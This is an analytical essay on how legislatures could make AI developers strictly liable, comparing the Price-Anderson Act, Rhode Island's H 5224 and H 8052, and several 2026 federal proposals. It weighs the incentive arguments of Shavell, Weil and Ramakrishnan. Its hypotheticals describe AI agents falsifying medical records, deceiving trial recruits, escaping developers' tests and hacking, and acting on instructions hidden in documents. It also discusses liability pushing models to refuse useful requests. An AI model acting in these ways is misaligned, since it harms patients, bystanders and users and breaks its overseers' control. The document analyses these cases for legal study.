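A legislature can make AI developers strictly liable without waiting for a court to decide that AI is abnormally dangerous. It can also specify which harms the developer must pay for, so courts do not have to infer the covered risk from their reasons for imposing liability. Existing laws and recent bills do this by naming a hazardous property, applying a test to the AI system's conduct, or setting a minimum size for the harm.

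### Naming a hazardous property

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 governs compensation for accidents at American nuclear sites. It defines a "nuclear incident" as an occurrence that causes injury, illness, death or loss of property "arising out of or resulting from the radioactive, toxic, explosive, or other hazardous properties" of nuclear material.

This is the harm-within-the-risk limit in statutory form. If a truck carrying uranium runs over a pedestrian and the cargo stays sealed, there has been no nuclear incident. There would be one if the crash broke a container and the contents poisoned the pedestrian, even if the poisoning was chemical rather than radioactive. A worker crushed by a heavy shipping cask could argue that its weight is one of the "other hazardous properties", but courts usually read a general phrase at the end of a list as covering only things similar to those listed.

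The definition does not make every operator strictly liable, because liability rules usually come from the law of the state where the incident happened. But the Act lets the government make operators waive the defense that they were not at fault when there is an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". In such an occurrence, nuclear material has escaped from where it is meant to be kept, in amounts the government considers substantial, and has caused or will probably cause substantial damage off the site. Congress therefore required an escape and a minimum size for the strictest form of liability, as well as harm from a hazardous property of the material.

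Congress later dealt separately with losses caused by fear. If officials order people to evacuate because a nuclear site poses an imminent danger, the Act covers liability for the evacuation even if nothing leaks. Without that provision, the evacuees would be in a similar position to the mink ranchers, because the material's hazardous properties never reached them.

A comparable AI statute could make a developer strictly liable for harm that results from its model's ability to design biological weapons or break into computer systems. This would use the capability description, with the list of abilities fixed in advance. The statute would partly answer Ramakrishnan's objection that nobody can say where dangerous capabilities begin, because a legislature can draw a somewhat arbitrary line, as it does with speed limits. The statute could also settle whether strict liability covers deliberate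 crimes. The Act's definition of a nuclear incident covers any "occurrence", whoever caused it, and the Act separately excludes acts of war.

The comparison with nuclear material is imperfect. Uranium is radioactive whoever handles it, while a model's abilities do harm only when someone or something uses them. Physicists can also measure radioactivity, and it will be the same hazard in twenty years, but a list of dangerous AI abilities would soon be out of date unless the legislature kept revising it or let an agency do so.

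### Rhode Island's human-conduct test

Rhode Island legislators have twice proposed a rule that does not depend on a list of abilities. Representative Lauren Carson and two colleagues introduced H 5224, *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, in January 2025. Under its central test, a developer is liable if the AI system's conduct would amount to negligence, an intentional tort or a crime "if undertaken by an adult human of sound mind".

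This test applies the negligence standard to the system's conduct rather than the developer's. Suppose an AI system driving a delivery van runs a red light and hits a cyclist. A human driver who did that would be negligent, so the developer pays even if it trained and tested the system as well as anyone could. An employer is similarly liable when an employee carelessly injures someone on the job, however well the employer chose and trained that employee.

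Many torts and crimes require a particular state of mind, such as an intention to deceive. The bill addresses this with a presumption. If a hospital's AI agent enters a false weight for a patient to get a larger dose past the pharmacy, the jury considers whether a nurse who did the same would have meant to deceive. If so, the jury must treat the agent as having that intention unless persuaded otherwise. The developer cannot argue that AI systems cannot have mental states.

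The bill applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 calculations at a cost of over $100 million, and to certain models derived from them. It covers only injuries to people who were not using the model, and it excludes defamation. It also excludes nearly all misuse, because there is no strict liability if the user, or a company that modified the model, intended the harmful conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it.

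The system's conduct must also have "proximately" caused the injury. The harm-within-the-risk limit therefore still applies, but to the system's conduct rather than to the business of developing AI. If a pharmacist goes to the storeroom for more sedative because of the agent's false entry and a shelf falls on her, she would not have been hurt without that entry. But the risk of falling shelves is not one of the reasons for prohibiting people from falsifying medical records, so the developer would probably not be strictly liable to her.

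### The "capabilities failure" defense

H 5224 gives a developer a defense if the injury came from a "capabilities failure". In such a failure, the model did its task less well than the user intended or could reasonably expect, but its conduct would not have been negligent, tortious or criminal in a human. For example, the developer has the defense if a model diagnoses indigestion when the patient is having a heart attack, and a careful doctor might have made the same mistake.

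The defense covers only excusable mistakes, not all honest ones as its name suggests. An agent that copies a weight of 110 pounds as 110 kilograms has also fallen short of what its user expected. A nurse who did that would probably be negligent, so the developer would have to pay. The bill therefore imposes liability for careless ordinary errors but not for reasonable ones. A court using the control description would probably exclude both from strict liability.

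The defense adds little in H 5224, because a victim already has to show that the system's conduct would have been wrongful in a human, which also shows that there was no capabilities failure. The same is largely true of the bill's other defense, that the model met the standard of care for humans who do the same job. Both are defenses only to strict liability, so the victim could still sue the developer for its own negligence.

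These defenses became much more important in the second bill, H 8052, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure*, which Carson and three colleagues introduced in February 2026. There, each is "an absolute defense to liability, including liability under the common law or existing statutes". Suppose a developer's own tests show that its diagnostic model misses heart attacks in women far more often than doctors do, and it releases the model without a warning. A woman dies after the model misses a heart attack that a careful doctor might also have missed. Her family could still sue the developer under H 5224 for failing to warn, but under H 8052 the developer could defeat that suit by showing that this particular mistake was excusable. Although H 8052 is meant to help victims, it would leave this family worse off than under present law.

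The two bills differ in other ways:

| | H 5224 (2025) | H 8052 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Very large models and certain models derived from them | Any AI system |
| Who can recover | Only people who were not using the model | Anyone injured |
| What the user or a modifier did | No strict liability if they intended the conduct or could reasonably have anticipated it | No strict liability if they intended the conduct or it resulted from their negligence |
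| Effect of a capabilities failure | Defeats strict liability | Defeats every kind of liability |

The change in the row on users closes a gap in H 5224. Since the OpenAI breaches of July 2026, anyone who runs a capable agent could reasonably anticipate that it might break into someone else's computers. Under H 5224, the user's ability to anticipate this might end the developer's strict liability even if the user had been careful, and the victim could then have nobody to sue. Under H 8052, the user's role ends that liability only if the user was careless or ill-intentioned.

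Neither version works well when the developer is also the user, as OpenAI was when it tested its own agents. If the developer ran the test negligently, the condition for strict liability is not met, and the victim has to sue for negligence instead. A cautious plaintiff would bring both claims and let the jury choose between them.

H 8052's defenses still apply to a "covered model or covered model derivative", but the bill no longer defines those terms because its sponsors removed the size requirement. A court would have to decide whether the terms now mean any AI system or have no meaning.

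H 5224 did not pass. H 8052 went to the House Judiciary Committee, where business groups opposed it in the spring. As of early December 2026, there was no sign that H 8052 had become law.

### The case for the bills and the objections

The sponsors argued that the law leaves some victims with nobody to sue. If an AI system misbehaves in a way its user neither wanted nor could have expected, the user is not at fault, and the victim will struggle to prove that the developer was careless. Senator Victoria Gu, who sponsored the Senate version of the 2025 bill, said that it "narrowly focuses on accidental harms", according to the Rhode Island General Assembly's *Sen. Gu, Rep. Carson introduce bill to set liability standards for AI* (2025). Weil called the bill "balanced" and "innovation-friendly" in the same announcement, and argued that companies that develop and deploy "powerful but poorly controlled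 AI systems" put innocent people at risk and are not always held accountable.

Weil's defense is close to the control description, but the bill is broader, covering careless errors as well as misaligned actions. An AI system that runs a red light because it failed to detect the signal may be no harder to control than an ordinary machine. The better argument for covering that accident is that an injured cyclist could have sued a human driver and should not lose that protection because the driver was a machine.

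The trade group TechNet (2026), whose hundred members include some of the largest technology companies, asked the committee not to advance H 8052. It argued that the law usually reserves strict liability for inherently dangerous activities, not general-purpose technology. This fairly describes the doctrine for blasting, but it omits employers' liability for their employees' negligence, which applies even in the safest businesses.

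TechNet also objected to the presumption about mental states, calling it an "unworkable legal fiction" because AI systems only produce outputs based on statistical patterns. The objection is not decisive, because a jury can compare a system's behavior with a person's without believing that the system has a mind. It is more serious when the same behavior has different causes in people and machines. A researcher who invents a study showing that two drugs are safe together is almost certainly lying, while a language model that does so may have made an error. The presumption would treat that error as a lie until the jury is persuaded otherwise.

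On the defenses, TechNet wrote that there is no established human standard of care for a model that performs many functions, and that it would be hard to distinguish a capabilities failure from wrongful conduct. The bill requires a standard only for the function the model was performing when it caused the injury. Courts have long experience of judging doctors and drivers, but none of judging work that no human does, such as coordinating hundreds of agents at once. Strange mistakes may be easier to classify than TechNet expects. For example, a human who mistook a clearly visible stop sign for a speed limit sign would be careless, so the developer of a system that made the same mistake would be liable.

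TechNet's point about causation is weaker. H 8052 requires a victim to trace the injury only to what the system did, not to a specific development decision, which TechNet wrote is exceptionally difficult. One of the main purposes of strict liability is to spare victims that further step.

The objection about open-source models is stronger. H 8052 defines a developer as anyone who trains a model or fine-tunes an existing one, so it would cover a student who adapts a small free model and shares it. That student could be strictly liable for an accident involving a stranger's product if the stranger was not negligent. H 5224's size requirement would have excluded the student. TechNet would go much further and add defenses for reasonable care and for following recognized safety frameworks, but a reasonable-care defense would largely turn the bill back into negligence law.

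The Rhode Island Business Coalition (2026), which represents 6,280 businesses, argued mainly that a model's original developer has "little to no visibility or control" over how other companies use the model, and that each company should be responsible for the steps it controls. The coalition described the bill as limited to certain models and to harm to non-users, which was true of the 2025 bill but not of H 8052.

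The coalition's argument is persuasive for a model that several companies have modified and built into a product. It is weak when a developer runs an agent on its own servers, and it has no force when the agent escapes from the developer's own test. Both bills already excuse the developer to some extent when an intermediary is at fault, so the remaining dispute is over accidents in which nobody in the chain was careless. Someone innocent has to bear the loss from those accidents, and the coalition doesn't explain why that should be the victim.

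### Size thresholds

Other texts define a catastrophe by the number of victims or the cost of the damage. In October 2026, Anthropic proposed a safety bill that sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*).

A limit based only on the size of the harm differs from the harm-within-the-risk limit because it ignores how the harm came about. If a model misreads the same kind of scan in many hospitals and 60 patients die, the harm is large enough, although each death resulted from an ordinary error. The harm is too small if a model designs a pathogen that kills one laboratory worker, even though this is exactly what people fear from such a model.

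A size threshold would also work badly in a lawsuit. With a threshold of 51 injuries, for example, 50 people injured by an AI system could not use strict liability, but 51 could. A victim's rights would depend on how many other people were hurt, and perhaps on whether a court treated several accidents as one. A regulator does not have this problem because it acts before anyone is hurt, and a threshold helps it decide which dangers companies should plan for.

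Most catastrophic-risk laws are therefore regulatory. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion only to define the risks that frontier developers must assess and disclose. The state can fine a developer that breaks these rules, but the statute does not make the developer compensate people harmed by its model. Anthropic's threshold is also part of a safety bill, and defining a catastrophe does not by itself give victims a right to damages.

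Besides setting a minimum amount of harm, SB 53 requires that the harm come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass harm, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack or would be a crime such as murder or theft if a human did it. A legislature that wanted to impose strict liability could adopt this list of model behaviors without the minimum amount of harm.

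### Three kinds of harm under each method

The table assumes that a legislature has used each method to impose strict liability. The column on hazardous properties assumes a list that includes weapons design and advanced hacking.

| Harm | Hazardous property | Human-conduct test, as in Rhode Island | Size threshold alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Covered if a listed ability caused the harm | Not covered if the user intended the conduct | Covered if the harm is large enough |
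| Misaligned action | Covered if a listed ability caused the harm | Covered if the conduct would be wrongful in a human | Covered if the harm is large enough |
| Ordinary error | Rarely covered | Covered if a human would have been negligent | Covered if the harm is large enough |

The Rhode Island test and a list of hazardous properties give nearly opposite results. If a terrorist uses a model to design a pathogen, the developer would be strictly liable under the list, but the victims would have to prove negligence under the Rhode Island bills. If an agent lies to people to get them to join a drug trial, the list would not apply because no listed ability is involved, but the Rhode Island bills would, because a human recruiter who did the same would be committing a tort. A state that wanted strict liability in both cases would need both rules.

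The Rhode Island bills could still cover some misuse. An attacker might hide instructions in a document that someone else's AI agent later reads. If the agent follows them and injures a third person, the agent's user did not intend the harm and may not have been careless, and the attacker was arguably never a "user" of the model.

### Federal proposals in the autumn of 2026

The Trump administration has encouraged the idea that lawsuits can keep AI safe. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability laws would work better than new rules. Legal experts doubt that existing law is adequate. In *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, Stanciuc (2026) quotes Weil's warning that an agent could do something that would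 be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, responded on October 7 with the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act, or CLAIM Act. Targeted News Service reported that it is a discussion draft, published for comment before a bill is formally introduced. According to Stanciuc, it concerns liability rather than regulation and would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care. Wu (2026) writes in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm caused by their agents.

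The draft therefore resembles H 5224, which was also strict and protected people other than the user. The word "misconduct" in the draft's title suggests that it has a conduct test too, whose reach would depend on what counts as misconduct. If an agent's careless mistakes count, the developer would be liable for the misread weight in the hospital. If only acts such as hacking and fraud count, the draft would be closer to the control description.

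Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, chose a narrower approach in their AI Agent Accountability Act. The bill would make companies liable for reckless design and users liable for reckless deployment, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). At a hearing on September 30, Hawley summed up the principle as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). That phrase describes strict liability well, but the bill requires recklessness.

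The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. According to *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to adopt reasonable safeguards. The bill singles out one dangerous ability, as Congress singled out nuclear material, but it still requires fault, so a developer whose reasonable safeguards failed would not be liable under it.

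For a company in Hugging Face's position, the bill has one advantage over strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities. The existing hacking law lets victims recover the cost of responding to a break-in and restoring their data without showing physical harm, usually once their losses reach $5,000. That minimum is also a size threshold in a liability statute, but it is low enough to exclude only trivial claims.

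Roll Call described the bill as "upcoming" on the morning of October 1. Hawley and Murphy had introduced it by that evening, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

According to Liu, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged senators at the September 30 hearing to consider strict liability when an AI agent kills or physically injures someone or damages critical infrastructure. His suggestion defines the kind of harm but not the risk it must come from. It would exclude the theft of Hugging Face's data but cover any fatal mistake by a medical agent, even one that a careful doctor might have made. To exclude such mistakes, Congress would have to add a conduct test or a list of dangerous abilities.

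An earlier bipartisan bill, the AI LEAD Act of 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems, including claims for defective design and failure to warn, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A victim bringing one of those claims would have to show what was wrong with the product or its warnings, so Congress would not need to say what makes AI abnormally dangerous.

Several other federal proposals are mainly regulatory. Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal want the Department of Energy to test advanced AI for the risk of "adverse AI incidents", which include loss of control, weaponization by foreign adversaries and "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". A testing program can work with a list this broad, but nobody could use it to decide who owes damages to whom. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,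 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing for a vote in mid-September.

Trahan also has a regulatory draft, the Great American AI Act, which would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks, report incidents and submit to outside audits (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *Frequently Asked Questions*, 2026). Its penalties and injunctions would apply when developers fail to comply and would not compensate anyone for an injury. On the day Trahan released the CLAIM Act, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee proposed a separate framework for "catastrophic" AI risks, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

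There was no sign by early December 2026 that Congress had passed any of these proposals. A wider bipartisan effort in the Senate had stalled by September 29, and it was then unclear whether the negotiators could introduce a bill before the November election (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The negotiators' draft combined a duty of care for AI companies with a federal power to block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care points toward negligence, so the draft would not have needed to define a covered risk. It would also have overridden state AI laws. If Congress revives that provision, a strict liability statute like Rhode Island's might not survive, though state courts could perhaps still apply ordinary tort rules to AI.

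## What a narrow or wide limit does to developers' incentives

A developer that must pay for more of the harm from its systems has more reason to prevent that harm, but also more reason to hold back useful systems or make them refuse requests. Whether strict liability should be limited to harm from the covered risk therefore depends partly on why courts impose it and whether those reasons apply to every harm.

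### Which reasons for strict liability stop at the covered risk

Two of the six reasons for strict liability that Simons draws from the Third Restatement's comments also apply to harms outside the covered risk. One is that strict liability leads to better choices about how much of an activity to undertake, and the other is that evidence of carelessness may be lost. A company that sends out more dynamite trucks will hit more pedestrians as well as cause more explosions, and it would plan its trips better if it paid for both. A model's opacity can make a developer's carelessness hard to prove whether the model has misdiagnosed a patient or broken into a bank.

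Reciprocity gives the limit more support. As Simons explains it, people whose activity creates more than the normal background risk should compensate "those harmed by the additional risk". When a truck carries dynamite, the dynamite adds to the normal risks of the road, but the truck itself does not. Similarly, an AI system that misdiagnoses patients no more often than doctors do adds nothing to the risk patients already face, but an agent that may break into the hospital's network does add to it.

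The comments also point out that a blaster takes the risk for its own profit while the neighbors get little of the benefit. On its own, this reason could justify holding a developer liable for any harm to a bystander, since the developer profits from every use of its model. The reason is weaker where many people share the benefits, as they do with medical answers and programming help. Simons concedes that it is hard to say who benefits, because blasting makes construction cheaper for everyone.

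According to another comment, blasting causes harm "essentially on its own". This would favor strict liability for misaligned actions over misuse, which involves an attacker. Simons rejects this reasoning because if a driver has a heart attack and the car hits a pedestrian, most people would say that the driver alone caused the injury, yet the driver is not strictly liable. The last of the six reasons is the community's sense of fairness. People accept familiar risks more readily than new ones, which is a reason to treat a wrong diagnosis differently from an escaped agent. Simons, however, would not rely mainly on public feeling.

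A seventh possible reason for strict liability is that a large company can spread the cost of almost any harm among its customers. This reason would extend liability furthest, because it applies whatever risk the harm came from. The Third Restatement rejects it for dangerous activities, and Simons agrees, partly because the victims usually have no commercial relationship with the company.

Simons concludes that the accepted reasons for strict liability would justify far more of it than courts impose, perhaps even for a golf ball that hits a passerby. He suspects that courts accept strict liability more easily when the burden is modest, and thinks the Restatement should admit this. Like Prosser's call for reasonable limits, a wish to keep the burden modest is a reason to have some limit, but not specifically the harm-within-the-risk limit.

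### Shavell's case for wider liability

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues on economic grounds for extending strict liability to common activities such as driving, because courts cannot judge every precaution. A construction firm might know that a new crane would be safer than its old one, but also that nobody could easily prove the old one needed replacing. The firm may then keep the old crane under negligence, whereas under strict liability it compares the price of a new crane with the cost of the accidents it would prevent, regardless of what a court could have found out.

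Shavell also shows why careful people may do too much of a dangerous activity. Suppose that driving carefully on a trip costs the driver $50 in time and effort and creates an expected $70 of harm to others. The trip is socially worthwhile only if the driver values it at more than $120. Under negligence, a careful driver does not pay for the harm, and so will make the trip even if it is worth only $60 to them. An AI developer likewise decides how many copies of an agent to run and which jobs to give them.

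*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that negligence only requires developers to use well-established safety practices, while strict liability also rewards them for discovering new ones. That incentive is important when nobody knows how to make highly capable systems reliable.

These arguments apply to ordinary errors as well as to misuse and misaligned actions. But Shavell does not propose abolishing the harm-within-the-risk limit. He would still require that an activity be dangerous even when people are careful, because strict liability can prevent little further harm from an activity that care already makes safe. He would also make drivers strictly liable to pedestrians and cyclists, because driving itself is dangerous. On that view, a company whose truck hits a pedestrian would pay whether the truck was carrying dynamite or paper.

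Treating the two trucks alike avoids a problem that could arise if a court removed the limit only for AI. Suppose an AI system gets 2 diagnoses in 100 wrong and careful doctors get 3 wrong. If the developer pays for its system's mistakes and the doctors pay for none of theirs, the AI may cost the hospital more even though it is safer. The hospital might then keep using doctors, and more patients would receive wrong diagnoses. Shavell leaves medical malpractice out of his article, so he does not say whether careful doctors should pay too.

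He acknowledges that negligence gives potential victims more reason to protect themselves, because a careful defendant would not have to compensate them. He thinks this is usually a minor advantage, since people already want to avoid being hurt. The advantage is larger for ordinary AI errors that damage property, because a business can test a model's code before relying on it, while people can do very little to protect themselves from an engineered pathogen. This difference is one economic reason to be more cautious about strict liability for such errors.

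### Benefits that developers do not capture

Ramakrishnan objects that strict liability would make developers pay for all the harm their models cause, although they collect only part of the benefit. He imagines a developer deciding how readily its model should answer questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. An answer can prevent an accidental overdose, but a user could rely on it for self-harm. If the developer had to pay whenever that happened, it might train the model to "clam up far more often than is desirable". Under negligence, it would pay only if providing the information was unjustified.

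Suppose, using invented figures, that an average answer is worth $3 to the person asking, beyond what they pay for it. The developer earns 2 cents from the answer, and the expected harm is 10 cents. The answer is clearly worth giving, but a strictly liable developer would lose 8 cents on it and would do better to refuse.

The same pressure could affect which products a company offers. Ramakrishnan points out that some users of consumer chatbots have mental-health problems, so a developer might prefer equally profitable work for businesses. He also thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines from the market.

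Weil replies that governments should reward AI's wider benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes. Weil calls letting developers leave victims with the cost of accidents a "poorly targeted implicit subsidy". Shavell makes the same point about a blasting job that does $5,000 of harm and brings the community $1,000 in benefits for which nobody pays the blaster. The blaster should bear a net cost of $4,000, which is exactly what strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy achieves. Under negligence, a careful blaster would pay nothing.

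Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not stop a model from refusing useful requests. The developer in the dosage example would still lose 8 cents on every answer if it received a $100 million grant. The government would have to pay at least 8 cents for each useful answer, and therefore decide which answers were useful. Shavell's subsidy is easier to imagine because the government could pay by the job. Ramakrishnan doubts that a legislature would or should create such a detailed scheme for AI.

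He has the better argument about refusals, but Weil is more convincing on precautions that make a model safer without making it much less useful, because a developer that pays for harm has good reason to adopt them.

The harm-within-the-risk limit removes much of the pressure on developers to make their models refuse ordinary requests. Explaining the dose of a common medicine is not a dangerous ability, and a correct answer is not a loss of control, so under either description of the risk the developer would not be strictly liable if a user relied on the answer to self-harm. The pressure remains where a useful request involves a covered ability. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a user who asks for code that someone could use in an attack but who probably has an innocent purpose. If hacking is within the covered risk, the developer still has a strong reason to make its model refuse.

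### One developer's costs under three rules

Another example, also with invented figures, shows the limit's possible benefits and drawbacks. A developer takes all the care that courts require, but its model still causes an average of $160 million in physical harm a year. Misuse accounts for $24 million, misaligned actions for $16 million and ordinary errors for $120 million.

Suppose a court accepts both the capability and the control descriptions, all misuse involves dangerous abilities, and an attacker's crime does not relieve the developer of liability. Strict liability with the limit then covers misuse and misaligned actions but not ordinary errors.

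The developer is considering three measures, none of which courts yet require:

- a monitor that costs $6 million a year and prevents $10 million of harm from misaligned actions;
- a program that checks the model's answers, costs $10 million a year and prevents $30 million of harm from ordinary errors;
- a three-month delay in the release, which costs $25 million in profit and avoids a quarter of the year's harm.

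| | Negligence | Strict liability with the limit | Strict liability without the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly bill without any of the measures | $0 | $40 million | $160 million |
| Liability avoided by the $6 million monitor | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
| Liability avoided by the $10 million answer checker | $0 | $0 | $30 million |
| Liability avoided by the $25 million delay | $0 | $10 million | $40 million |

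Under negligence, the developer has no financial reason to adopt any of these measures. Under strict liability with the limit, it buys the monitor but not the answer checker. Without the limit, it buys both and delays the release. The limit therefore does not weaken the developer's reason to prevent misaligned actions, but it removes the financial reason to buy an answer checker that would have prevented $30 million of harm for $10 million. It also leaves the victims of ordinary errors with $120 million of losses.

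Whether the delay is worthwhile depends partly on benefits that do not appear in the developer's accounts. If three months of access to the model is worth $50 million to the public beyond what people pay for it, the delay costs $75 million in total and avoids only $40 million of harm, so the developer without the limit is wrong to delay. If the uncounted benefit is only $5 million, the delay costs $30 million, which is less than the harm it avoids, and the developer with the limit releases the model too early.

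The zeros in the negligence column understate what the developer could owe. Once other companies use the answer checker successfully, a jury could find that a careful developer would have bought it. Negligence law can therefore restore some of the incentive that the limit removes, but only after someone has developed the precaution and shown that it works.

A jury might also find the release itself negligent, though Weil doubts that courts would consider so broad a question. Ramakrishnan cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. That ruling resolves Weil's doubt about indefensible releases. It is less helpful when a release is defensible but should have come three months later, which a jury would find hard to judge.

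### Harms that a developer could never pay for

The example assumes that the developer can pay its bill. Ramakrishnan considers one with $5 billion in assets whose model could do $200 billion in damage. The developer can choose among three safety programs. His figures imply these expected costs:

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected damage to others | Developer's expected loss of its own assets |
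|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is easily the best for society. But a strictly liable developer can lose no more than its assets, so the basic program costs it the least, at $60 million including the expected loss.

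Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the developer more reason to be careful, because a jury might excuse a developer that had adopted a stronger program. On his figures, the developer would pay $50 million for the advanced program, if that were enough to avoid liability, rather than bear an expected cost of $60 million. But it would not pay $200 million for the comprehensive program, even if that guaranteed a win in court.

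This problem is most serious for a narrow limit that covers little besides catastrophes, since developers could never pay for most of the harm it covers. Weil proposes awarding punitive damages after near misses. In the drug-trial example, 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. If a jury finds that using the system also created a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, that risk has an expected cost of $2 billion. Divided among the participants, this comes to $20 million each in punitive damages. Weil would also require developers to carry more insurance as their models become more dangerous, so that they pay for the risk before anything goes wrong.

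Chen and Hua's economic model in *Product Safety in the Age of AI* gives another reason to cover smaller harms. The model covers products such as self-driving cars, which can cause both ordinary accidents and extreme harm too large for anyone to pay for. They find that making companies pay more than the actual harm from ordinary accidents can discourage excessive autonomy and benefit society, even when it reduces research and development. A limit that excluded those accidents would remove this incentive. But Chen and Hua also find that liability alone cannot produce the best result when companies can aim their research at the extreme risk, and that regulation may work better.

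### Avoiding evidence of which risk caused a harm

Ramakrishnan warns that any tort liability can discourage developers from investigating risks, because their findings may become evidence against them. He thinks strict liability could make this worse. A developer may have logs proving that an attacker used a model on its servers, but if it has published the weights, the victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Fear of liability could therefore encourage developers to publish weights, which is more dangerous. Under negligence, a jury could hold that decision against the developer, and Ramakrishnan sees no similar deterrent under strict liability. This overstates the difference, since victims can usually bring a negligence claim as well.

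The limit gives developers another reason to avoid keeping evidence. In the hospital case, a full record of the agent's actions might show whether it misread the patient's weight or falsified it. Without the limit, the developer would pay either way and gain nothing by leaving the cause uncertain. Under the limit, it pays only if the family can show that the cause was probably covered, so a missing record could save the developer the whole award. The developer would still want to understand its agents well enough to prevent further deaths, but it might prefer not to keep a record that a court could obtain.

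A limit based on the developer's wishes could also discourage safeguards. The more restrictions a developer trains its model to follow, the more ways plaintiffs can argue that the model disobeyed, while a developer that restricts very little can say that its model behaved as intended. Geistfeld discusses a similar problem in product liability, the "perfection tax", which arises when courts treat a guardrail as malfunctioning whenever it departs from what the developer intended. Geistfeld would instead ask whether the guardrail performed more dangerously than consumers expected, given any adequate warning. A court applying the control description could likewise consider what bystanders can reasonably expect of a system, not just what its developer wanted.

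If a developer had not kept adequate logs, a court could make it prove that a harm came from an ordinary error. There is some precedent for this in *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), where the California Supreme Court made the defendant disprove causation, citing the parties' relative culpability and the difficulty the plaintiffs faced. Ramakrishnan notes that courts often relax the rules of proof for plaintiffs who have strong evidence of negligence, and suspects that plaintiffs relying on strict liability might get less help. A developer's failure to keep records could supply the missing evidence of fault. Shifting the burden of proof would give the developer in the example of the three rules a strong reason to keep good logs, because without them it might also have to pay for the $120 million in harm from ordinary errors.
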